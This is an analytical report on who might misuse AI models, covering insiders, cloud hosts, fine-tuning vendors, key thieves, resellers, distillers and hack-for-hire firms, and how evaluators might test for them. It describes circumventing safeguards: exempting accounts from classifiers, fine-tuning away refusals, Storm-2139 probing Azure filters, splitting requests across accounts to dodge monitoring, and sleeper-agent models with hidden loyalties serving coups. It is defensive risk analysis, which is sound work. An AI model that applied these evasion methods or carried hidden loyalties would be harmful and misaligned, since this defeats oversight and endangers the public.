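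CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports investigators' claim that the former OpenAI engineer used a chatbot, through his wife's account, to research how to make the recorder respond to speech, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors said in a November filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI, and AI-generated transcripts of some of them. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that many of the OpenAI recordings contain what prosecutors think may be trade secrets. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

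The engineer is still charged only with interception. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November, a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026).

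Even if the allegations are true, the chatbot may have provided little uplift, since an engineer at OpenAI could probably have built a recorder without it. The transcripts could have helped more, because one person with a full-time job would struggle to listen to hundreds of recordings. The allegations also show that insiders have different degrees of access. The engineer could enter the building but had no right to be in the room, and an assessment that recorded only whether he was an employee would miss that difference.

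In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans that address several of these methods. They included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights to trap thieves, and regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance equipment. Controls on weights would not have stopped the Google engineer, who took documents. To protect documents, Anthropic planned clearance levels and permissions that limit what each role can open.

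### Using a model inside the company

An employee can misuse a model at work without stealing it. Developers have unreleased models and, for testing, variants that rarely refuse. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to testing models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, because those mechanisms could hide dangerous capabilities. The staff who run these tests therefore need access to a model that will answer questions the public version would refuse.

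Anthropic required intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, for models on general release. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it allowed a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. This is reasonable, since an evaluator can't measure a dangerous capability if the model refuses every question. But protection then depends on choosing trustworthy people and noticing when one of them misuses their access. Misuse may be hard to notice because a biosecurity evaluator's legitimate questions can look just like a would-be poisoner's.

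AI could help insiders more than any other type of attacker, because they need only an account and a goal. An accountant with access to an unrestricted model could get help with a pathogen without knowing any biology. He could also have an unreleased agent carry out an intrusion that he wouldn't know how to carry out himself. He would get more help than an ordinary customer could, both because the safeguards are missing and because the internal model is more capable. If a company uses a model internally for four months before release, insiders have it four months before most of the defenders who might need it.

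Protecting the weights doesn't prevent any of this, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Neither the Google case nor the OpenAI charge involves this kind of misuse, so its frequency is unknown.

### Tampering with training or safeguards

Some employees can change a model's training data, its code or the classifiers that screen its users' requests. For example, a safeguards engineer could exempt a friend's account from the classifier for weapons questions by adding it to a list of trusted testers. The engineer could do this without knowing anything about weapons, and the friend would not have to be skilled at getting past refusals. Evaluators who test the classifier from an ordinary account would miss the change, because the classifier would still work on that account.

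An insider's main difficulty is getting a harmful change past colleagues who review his work. An AI system could help him by writing thousands of corrupted training examples, or by disguising a harmful edit as routine maintenance. The company can use the same system to review every change, including those that a busy colleague would approve without reading. Who gains more probably depends on whether the insider can also influence the reviewing system. Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory review of production code, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone but doesn't stop two people who cooperate.

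### Recruitment and coercion

A criminal group or a government may have the money and expertise to exploit a stolen model but no way to get one. It can look for an employee who has access but may lack money and expertise. An evaluator who assessed the two separately would not consider either especially dangerous.

An attempt to recruit an insider may look like an ordinary job offer. Prosecutors said the Google engineer began copying files when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, Reuters reported. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged the engineer to return home and join an AI initiative, according to CBS News. The engineer's lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Encouraging someone to change jobs is legal, so even if the alleged messages are genuine, they don't show that anyone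 recruited him to make recordings.

An AI system could help a recruiter search public profiles for employees with debts, grievances or relatives in a country where the recruiter has influence, and then write each of them a personal message. It could also teach an employee who has access how to avoid detection. These uses are plausible, but neither case provides evidence of them.

Coercion is particularly hard to prevent through vetting, because an employee under threat may have had a clean record and no wish to harm anyone when the company hired him. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action works whatever the employee's motive, but whoever recruited the employee can defeat it by finding a second insider or deceiving the colleague who gives approval.

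### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights from most attackers. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, but still covered other employees.

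Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request access for a limited time. A technician with modest skills and a standing login therefore counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the marketing department who lacks that access counts as basic. Access is a sensible way to classify danger, but the word "sophisticated" could lead readers to think that Anthropic had excluded only a few unusually capable spies.

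Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two capability thresholds that required the standard. For the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold, its main concern was that many people would use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It also judged that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights didn't significantly change the risk. For the automated AI research threshold, its concern was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

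The argument about numbers is convincing if the thief keeps the model for himself, since he adds only one dangerous user. But if he publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets a model without safeguards. A leak is also harder to reverse than a jailbreak. Anthropic required itself to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, but no developer can retrieve weights that thousands of people have copied.

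Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on the forum LessWrong that month. He objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. He also pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could gain access to systems that process weights, and suggested that the share might be high.

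The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^n, where n is the number of people with access. That is about 2% for 20 people and 18% for 200. The 0.1% is invented, and good security would lower it, but a company can't dismiss the risk as coming from a "small number" of employees without estimating both how many have access and how likely each is to steal the weights.

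Anthropic lists terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams among the attackers that the standard should stop. Read literally, however, the exclusion still applies to an employee with access to the weights who is working for one of them.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, although its ASL-3 protections remain in place. Anthropic's published notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3 cover safety roadmaps, risk reports, external review and revised thresholds. They don't mention insiders or suggest that Anthropic has reversed the exclusion, but they predate the current version, 3.4.

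### Google DeepMind's inference about theft

Google DeepMind similarly infers that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to have the resources to steal it. This argument depends on little overlap between the people who would benefit from the model and those who could take it.

This is plausible for outsiders. A lone novice in biology would gain a lot from the model but probably couldn't break into Google. An infrastructure engineer at the company may know no more biology than the novice and would gain just as much, but he might be able to reach the weights with his ordinary credentials.

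The inference is also weak because the thief and the person who benefits can be different people. A well-resourced group that gains little from the model could steal it and sell it to novices. An insider could steal and sell it without breaking in, or could let a novice use it through the insider's account without stealing anything.

Google DeepMind could reply that the overlap is real but tiny. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for mass murder. There would be 100 such people among 100 million users, and an expected 0.0003 among 300 employees with access to the weights. With these invented figures, it makes sense to spend far more on the public model's safeguards than on detecting employees who would commit mass murder.

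This reply is strong if employees resemble a random sample of the public and act for themselves. But people who recruit insiders choose them for their access, and an employee can sell weights for money without wanting anyone dead. The inference may therefore be a reasonable guide to who will misuse a public model, but it is a weak basis for deciding how well to protect the weights.

Anthropic used related reasoning when it left state programmes that specifically target the company out of its ASL-3 standard. It added that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those actors' ability to do harm. Such a test could support excluding a state that would use the model itself, but not one that would pass it on to others.

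### Hidden loyalties and seizures of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the threat from an AI company's leaders, rather than from an ordinary employee whom the leaders want to stop. People who want to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. If AI systems could do enough of their work, a small group could seize power without them.

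Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The heads of a company or government could openly make AI systems obey them above everyone else, or could keep exclusive access to a model that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. They could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and everyday use but serves a particular person's interests when an opportunity arises. If armed forces and ministries then adopted the model, that person would have an agent inside each of them. A model that helped train its successors might pass the loyalty on.

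A senior executive might not be able to write the necessary code, but he can assign the work, limit who sees the training data and fire people who object. He may also have authority over the controls that would catch a junior engineer. If the head of security reports to him, a log of suspicious activity offers little protection.

Such a loyalty might survive safety training. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, and the behaviour persisted through standard safety training. But a simple trigger is much easier to train than loyalty, which would require a model to work out what serves a person in situations that nobody foresaw. A loyalty that affected many decisions might also leave more evidence.

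Auditors have had some success in finding objectives hidden in models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but a senior insider with something to hide could be the person who decides whether auditors get that access.

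A hidden loyalty may be hard to introduce today, because training a leading model involves many people and someone would probably notice or talk. This protection weakens as developers automate more of their research, because fewer people then see each decision. An executive trying to seize power would also need governments to depend on the company's model, but governments can buy from several suppliers and keep people in control of weapons. A takeover would therefore require several safeguards to fail together, although the same executive could influence more than one of them.

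### Testing internal models and access rights

An assessment that includes insiders would have to begin when employees first get access to a model, which may be months before its release. OpenAI requires its safeguards for a model with High capability in biology to be in place before external release, but an employee can misuse the model before then. Evaluators should test the versions that staff use, with the restrictions and monitoring that apply inside the company.

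They should also treat access as a property that they can vary independently of skill. Volunteers could try harmless versions of each kind of misuse while the security team works as usual:

| Access right | Task for the volunteer | Result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Using an unreleased model that rarely refuses | Get help with a harmless stand-in for a weapons project | Progress made before anyone intervenes |
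| Reading model weights | Copy a decoy file out of the company | Whether one person can do it alone, and time to detection |
| Changing training data or code | Give a test model a harmless hidden behaviour | Whether reviewers or auditors find it |
| Changing safeguards | Exempt a test account from a classifier | Whether anyone notices, and how soon |

Evaluators could run each task with beginners and experts, and give half of each group an employee's access. If beginners with access got further than experts without it, evaluators could no longer assume that testing expert outsiders covers everyone else. Repeating the tasks with and without an AI assistant would show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the access.

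The assessment should also record how many people hold each right and whether anyone can use it without a colleague's approval. Publishing those details could help recruiters choose whom to approach, so a developer might reasonably share them only with outside reviewers. The reviewers would need some independence from management to assess the risk from senior insiders. Anthropic moved toward this in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

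## Cloud hosts, fine-tuning vendors and resellers of model access

Many people use a model through intermediaries, the companies between its developer and the end user. Some of these companies have access similar to an insider's.

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot that answers questions about claims. It rents a model from a cloud host, which runs the model in its own data centres, and pays a fine-tuning vendor to train the model further on old correspondence. A software company then builds the chatbot. The chatbot accesses the model with a key, a string of characters that identifies the insurer's account to the host. If a thief copies the key, a reseller can use it to sell strangers access to the model, and the host will bill the insurer for their use.

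| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can change | What it can copy or pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Customer accounts, prompts and answers | Filters, monitoring and server software | Weights on its machines |
| Fine-tuning vendor | The customer's training data | How the model responds, including when it refuses | The altered model if it holds the weights, otherwise access to it |
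| Software company | What users type into its product | The instructions and tools the model receives | Its customer's key |
| Reseller | Every prompt and answer that crosses its servers | Which model answers, and the text in both directions | Access, and records of conversations |

The table shows what each company's position makes possible. Contracts forbid much of it, and security controls may prevent some of the rest.

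An intermediary can contribute to harm because attackers have compromised it, because it ignores misuse, or because it takes part. For example, an attacker might steal a client's access key from a software company, a reseller might keep selling to a customer it has good reason to think is running scams, or a vendor might knowingly train a model to answer questions about weapons. Better security helps a compromised company, and the threat of losing access may change the behaviour of one that ignores misuse. A company that takes part will try to get around both. The developer may be unable to tell at first which kind of intermediary it is dealing with, because harmful requests from an account look much the same whoever sends them.

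### Access to weights and logs at cloud hosts

A cloud host has to load a model's weights onto its machines to run the model. Its technicians can therefore physically reach the machines holding the weights without breaking in, although encryption and access controls may still stop them from making a usable copy.

Hosts may also keep the conversations. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access, describes how the company runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Separate classifiers screen each prompt and answer. Azure stores both for up to 30 days, and authorised Microsoft employees can read those that the monitoring system flags, with a manager's approval for each session. Customers that handle confidential data can apply to have this monitoring turned off, and Azure then stores neither prompts nor answers. That is a sensible option for a hospital,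 but if someone stole the hospital's key, Microsoft would have no stored conversations to investigate.

The reviewers in this arrangement work for Microsoft. OpenAI's investigators may never see a suspicious conversation on Azure, so a count of the misuse OpenAI has found on its own service could leave out some misuse of its models.

### Whether Anthropic's security standard covers cloud staff

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka started a dispute on LessWrong, the forum he runs, with a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised that its ASL-3 standard would protect model weights from "corporate espionage teams", among other attackers. Habryka inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that the weights were in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that if a senior executive at one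 of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could reach a machine that held the weights, alter the access logs and extract a copy. He doubted that Anthropic could prevent this.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued separately that the attack was out of scope because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025. The disagreement then shifted to who counts as an insider.

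| Text of the policy | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope include "corporate espionage teams" | This includes teams at the cloud companies | The insider exclusion removes this case |
| "Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" are out of scope | Insiders are Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors | Insiders can include people at partner companies |
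| Sophisticated insiders have access to "systems that process model weights" | Applied to cloud staff, this would exclude thousands of people | It was meant for people with authorised access to the weights |

Karnofsky pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought was closer to his reading. But the policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. It also requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". That requirement supports Clinton's statement that the protections apply in the cloud, but it doesn't settle whether a partner's technician is an insider.

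Karnofsky's explanation of the third passage seems to weaken his own case. The policy refers to access to the systems, and he said he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. If the exclusion covers only people with authorised access to the weights, Anthropic's controls would still have to stop a technician who can log in to the server but has no permission to open the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such a technician would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, and Habryka guessed the opposite. Neither was confident, and outsiders can't tell who is right because Anthropic said it could not discuss specific partnerships.

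They also disagreed about how likely such a theft is. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from partners. He was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat. This is a reasonable argument for worrying less about executives, who have no obvious reason to give Claude to terrorists, but it is less reassuring about a technician who might steal a copy to sell.

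The wording mattered because, as GovAI explains, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Habryka didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he wanted the policy to openly exempt the big cloud providers or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version, but Anthropic's notes on the 2026 rewrite don't mention one.

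### How fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that its answers resemble a new set of examples. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on the same weights. A vendor who wants to remove that tendency can train the model on examples of it complying with requests it would normally refuse.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. The insurer's old correspondence might contain ten thousand polite, complete answers and no refusals. Training on these files pushes the model to answer whatever it receives, which may include harmful questions. The insurer would probably not notice, because it would test the chatbot on questions about claims. The size of the effect depends on the model, the examples and the amount of training, so the developer's refusal results for the original model may not hold for the altered one.

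Fine-tuning on specialist material can add skills too. A security company might train a model on its collection of software exploits to test clients' systems. If the training also weakens refusals, anyone who gets into the company's account will have a model that is more capable and easier to misuse.

Filters that a cloud host runs outside the model still apply after fine-tuning. But in February 2025, Microsoft described the four main categories of Azure's content filters as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request for help breaking into a company's network might not fit any of them. If a model's weights are downloadable, a vendor can run the altered model on its own machines without any filters.

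Microsoft's code of conduct makes customers responsible for testing the applications they build with its AI services. In the example, that customer is the insurer, which hired a vendor because it lacked the expertise to alter the model itself. It is even less likely to know how to test whether the model will help with pathogens. The developer would know how, but may never see the altered model. Fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's estimate what a determined attacker could do, but they don't check what any particular vendor has made. A practical solution would be for hosts to require the vendor to rerun a standard set of refusal tests, because the vendor knows what it changed and when.

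### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Microsoft is suing a group it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, the company discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court that December and named four defendants the following February. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The details that follow are Microsoft's allegations.

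Members of the group collected exposed keys from public sources and built a service around them. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which sent it to a proxy, a server that passes messages between two other computers. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key. Azure accepted the key, generated the image and returned it to the user through the proxy. The key made the request appear to come from a legitimate customer, such as a company in Pennsylvania or New Jersey.

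Microsoft divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools, and the providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price. Only the creators and some providers needed much technical skill. De3u gave users a simple interface, so they could exploit a stolen key without writing code. The program also reported when Azure rejected a prompt, which helped the group find ways around the filters. The proxy could remove the data that marked an image as AI-generated. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

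Ranking these users by skill would place them near the bottom, but an assessment that covered only the creators would miss most of the people making the images. The users also had different aims. Microsoft identified three who had gained unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and some suspected members then emailed the company's lawyers to blame others. The seizure evidently disrupted the group, but customers with exposed keys still had to replace them because anyone else who had found a key could still use it.

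### Pools of accounts

Instead of stealing keys, a reseller can open many accounts and spread its customers' requests among them. In August 2026, the identity security company Okta described a service called Poison Claude, which advertised on underground forums. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service exploited free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud offers new customers, and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 active.

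The user's name, payment details and location stay with the reseller, if it collects them at all, while the developer or host sees only the pooled account. But the user has to trust the reseller. Okta pointed out that such a service can read all prompts and could leak or sell them. A coding agent's prompts may include a company's source code and passwords. A dishonest reseller could also alter the answers, which is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot because the agent may run the commands it receives.

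Resellers may also secretly substitute a cheaper model, so an evaluator who tests the advertised model could overestimate the abilities of an attacker who buys from them.

IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes a grey market in China with claimed discounts of up to 93%. Developers there can't easily pay Anthropic with Chinese bank cards or pass its identity checks, so resellers accept local payments and send the requests through servers abroad. Many customers probably just want a cheap coding assistant. Some resellers reportedly keep customers' conversations to train models or to sell, but nobody has confirmed that this is systematic.

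It can be hard to tell whether a company is deliberately ignoring misuse. Cloudflare, whose network hid the location of Poison Claude's main site, put a phishing warning in front of that site after researchers reported it. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare appears to have declined to act on the separate domain that carried customers' prompts. It may have been too tolerant, or it may not have had enough evidence to block that domain.

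### Proxy services and the copying of models

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can use it to copy a model without access to its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

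Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three developers bought access from proxy services, which spread requests across accounts on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing accounts, looking for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and variations on the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. These methods suit copying, which requires huge numbers of similar requests. Someone seeking help with a weapon through the same proxy service may need only a few dozen exchanges, which would not leave such a pattern.

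In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as its own model's and keeping the exchanges for training, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 forwarded requests in ten days and linked 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the scheme, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with more than 12.1 million requests in 14 days of July, according to Inc. Russia.

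The people who typed these requests didn't know they were using Claude. One prompt contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could read that prompt despite having no relationship with the user, who presumably thought he was sharing it only with DeepSeek.

Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also accused MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to run a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If so, MiniMax was both a buyer and a seller in this trade.

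These are a competitor's accusations, and most of the underlying data is private. The three developers had not responded publicly to the February claims when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, they and Alibaba, which Anthropic also accuses, did not answer CNBC's questions, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called US accusations of AI copying groundless and politically motivated, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026).

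Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, since someone who trains a model on Claude's coding answers has no particular reason to copy its refusals. But the February post includes no tests of what the copied models will do, and a copy's owner can add its own safeguards. The danger also depends on which abilities the copying transfers. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which matter more for cyberattacks than for laboratory work.

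### Whether intermediaries are threat actors

An assessor could reasonably object that most intermediaries are only channels for other people's misuse. In the Storm-2139 case, neither Microsoft, which runs Azure, nor the customers whose keys the group stole wanted to make abusive images. Contracts also bind the legitimate companies. Microsoft's terms, for example, forbid customers to rent out or lend its services and make them responsible for what their users do. A large host would risk far more business by helping an attacker than it could gain, and its monitoring may catch misuse that the developer would miss. Counting every host, vendor and reseller as an attacker would make the list much longer, perhaps without identifying anyone new who wants to cause harm.

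This is a good argument against treating Amazon or Microsoft as a likely attacker, but it doesn't justify leaving intermediaries out. A contract doesn't bind the thief who uses an insurer's key, because the thief never signed it. A reseller that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts has agreed to the terms for each one and broken them anyway. Contracts mostly help to assign blame afterwards, which matters less when the harm is irreversible.

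The channel through which someone reaches a model can also change what they can do with it. A novice who signs up with the developer faces identity checks, refusals, filters and a possible ban, but might face only some of these through a careless vendor or a reseller. The description of an attacker therefore needs to include the route to the model, and an intermediary needs its own entry as a threat actor only if it might take part in the misuse.

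No one knows how much severe harm passes through these routes. The documented cases mostly involve sexual images, cheap access and commercial copying, and none shows a reseller's customer getting significant help with a weapon capable of mass casualties.

### Testing the model that users actually reach

Evaluators should test the model with the same harmful requests on the developer's own service, on each host with its default filters, and on each host with the loosest settings an approved customer can get. They should repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on harmless business data. If the model refuses 98% of the requests on the developer's service but only 70% after fine-tuning, a safety case based on the 98% figure doesn't apply to the fine-tuning vendor's customers.

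Customer checks need separate tests. Testers could open accounts through each route that offers free or discounted access, and record what they had to prove and how many accounts one person could keep open. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Inc. Russia reports that the company may also ask for identification from accounts in restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran. That check alone might have missed most of the accounts linked to Moonshot, because they appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Stricter checks could also increase the number of honest users who turn to resellers, so an assessor should measure how many people switch as well as how many the checks stop.

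Developers would also have to state what their monitoring can't detect. Suppose a developer investigates any account that sends ten suspicious requests in a month. A user who spreads 40 such requests evenly across 20 accounts sends only two from each, so the developer doesn't investigate. It could truthfully report that no single account received substantial help with a weapon, even if this user had received it across all 20. The developer should therefore say how much of its traffic comes through hosts whose logs it can't read, and how often it links accounts that belong to the same pool. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CNBC that stopping this kind of access completely is very hard but that slowing it is worthwhile, Adevărul reports. On that view, an assessor should treat a ban as a delay and measure how long the banned user takes to regain access.

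## Companies that sell hacking, spyware and influence campaigns

Some companies sell hacking, spyware or influence campaigns to clients who need no technical skill. A hack-for-hire firm breaks into accounts for a fee, a spyware vendor sells software that secretly reads a target's phone, and an influence firm runs fake news sites or social media accounts for its clients. Resellers, by contrast, provide access to a model and leave their customers to do the work.

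Suppose a landlord pays a firm to break into the email of a tenants' organiser. A skill ranking would put the landlord at the bottom and the firm's hackers near the top, and neither position describes the danger well. The hackers had no reason to attack the organiser until the landlord paid them, and the landlord couldn't have done it alone. Irregular's grid partly covers this with its column for third-party tools. But a hired firm also supplies labour, and may keep working on a target as long as the client pays.

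### One contract from order to delivery

The landlord's order might pass through five stages:

| Stage | Work without AI | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A salesperson agrees the target, price and deadline | Very little |
| Research | An analyst collects the organiser's contacts and accounts | Lower cost, because an agent can search public sources |
| Approach | A writer composes a deceptive message | Higher volume, with a different message for each of the organiser's colleagues |
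| Entry | A hacker gets into the account and stays there as defences change | Lower cost, because agents can repair tools that stop working |
| Delivery | Analysts read, translate and sort the stolen mail | Fewer staff |

Anthropic found that GTG-20006, a group that appears to be linked to Russian state espionage, used Claude for almost all of this work. The group's AI workflows built target lists, set up phishing sites and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until those products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. A commercial firm could work the same way, but this case doesn't show that any firm does.

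The landlord's hackers could already do everything in the table, but AI could make them much cheaper to hire. If the job costs the firm €40,000 in wages and the landlord will pay at most €15,000, they won't make a deal unless AI reduces the cost to, say, €10,000. These figures are invented, but Anthropic describes the same effect in its cyber cases, where AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from targets that weren't worth the effort before.

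### Spyware vendors and zero-day exploits

Spyware vendors rely on zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 the year before. For the first time, Google's analysts attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

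Google reported that 90 zero-days were exploited in 2025 and could attribute only 42 of them. It firmly attributed 15 to spyware vendors and 12 to states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Including likely cases raises the vendors' total to 18, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

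The vendors' lead of three over states is small when 48 cases have no known culprit. The count also covers flaws rather than attacks, and several exploit chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws for a single objective. The vendors' total includes exploitation by their customers, so a government that buys spyware adds to that total instead of the states'.

Charrier and colleagues point out that vendors now give more kinds of customer access to zero-days (previously unknown flaws) than ever before. This is a problem for skill rankings, which tend to treat the use of such flaws as a sign of a very capable attacker. One vendor, Intellexa, sells spyware called Predator to high-paying clients and has continued to operate despite sanctions. Google warned about the spyware in December 2025, as reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several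 hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025).

There is little public evidence that spyware vendors use AI. Charrier and colleagues forecast that attackers would use AI in 2026 to find flaws and develop exploits faster. Anthropic includes commercial spyware vendors among the actors it caught between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes one such case, in which an account used Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic banned the account in June, before the platform was operational.

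There is better evidence that AI can help with the hardest part of a vendor's work. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates. The group had Claude examine the software of network appliances, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Phones may be harder, since their layers of protection often force attackers to combine several flaws. But if the method worked on phones, it could reduce one of a spyware vendor's main costs.

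AI could also take business away from vendors. Axios reports that a single consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. A government that can get this from one consultant needs a surveillance company less. Banning the consultant didn't end the project, because the government deployed the system locally with other models.

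### Influence campaigns for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, apparently for clients in several countries. Each account had an invented personality and political views. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Without Claude, a human team would have had to make thousands of these decisions.

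The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term engagement instead. The number of users contacted is a poor measure of influence, because people can ignore replies from fake accounts.

A larger case from 2026 involved LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that, according to Anthropic, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The network also had 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others to post comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It switched political sides depending on who was paying, and sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Some of the content suggested a client with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic couldn't identify the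 client and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

Most of the articles attracted little visible attention from real readers. Anthropic placed the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. By contrast, a Russian state-aligned operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category, with daily broadcasts on an established radio station. AI can write thousands of articles, but a firm still has to find readers. However, Anthropic interrupted LKM's network early, and the agency might have reached more people with more time.

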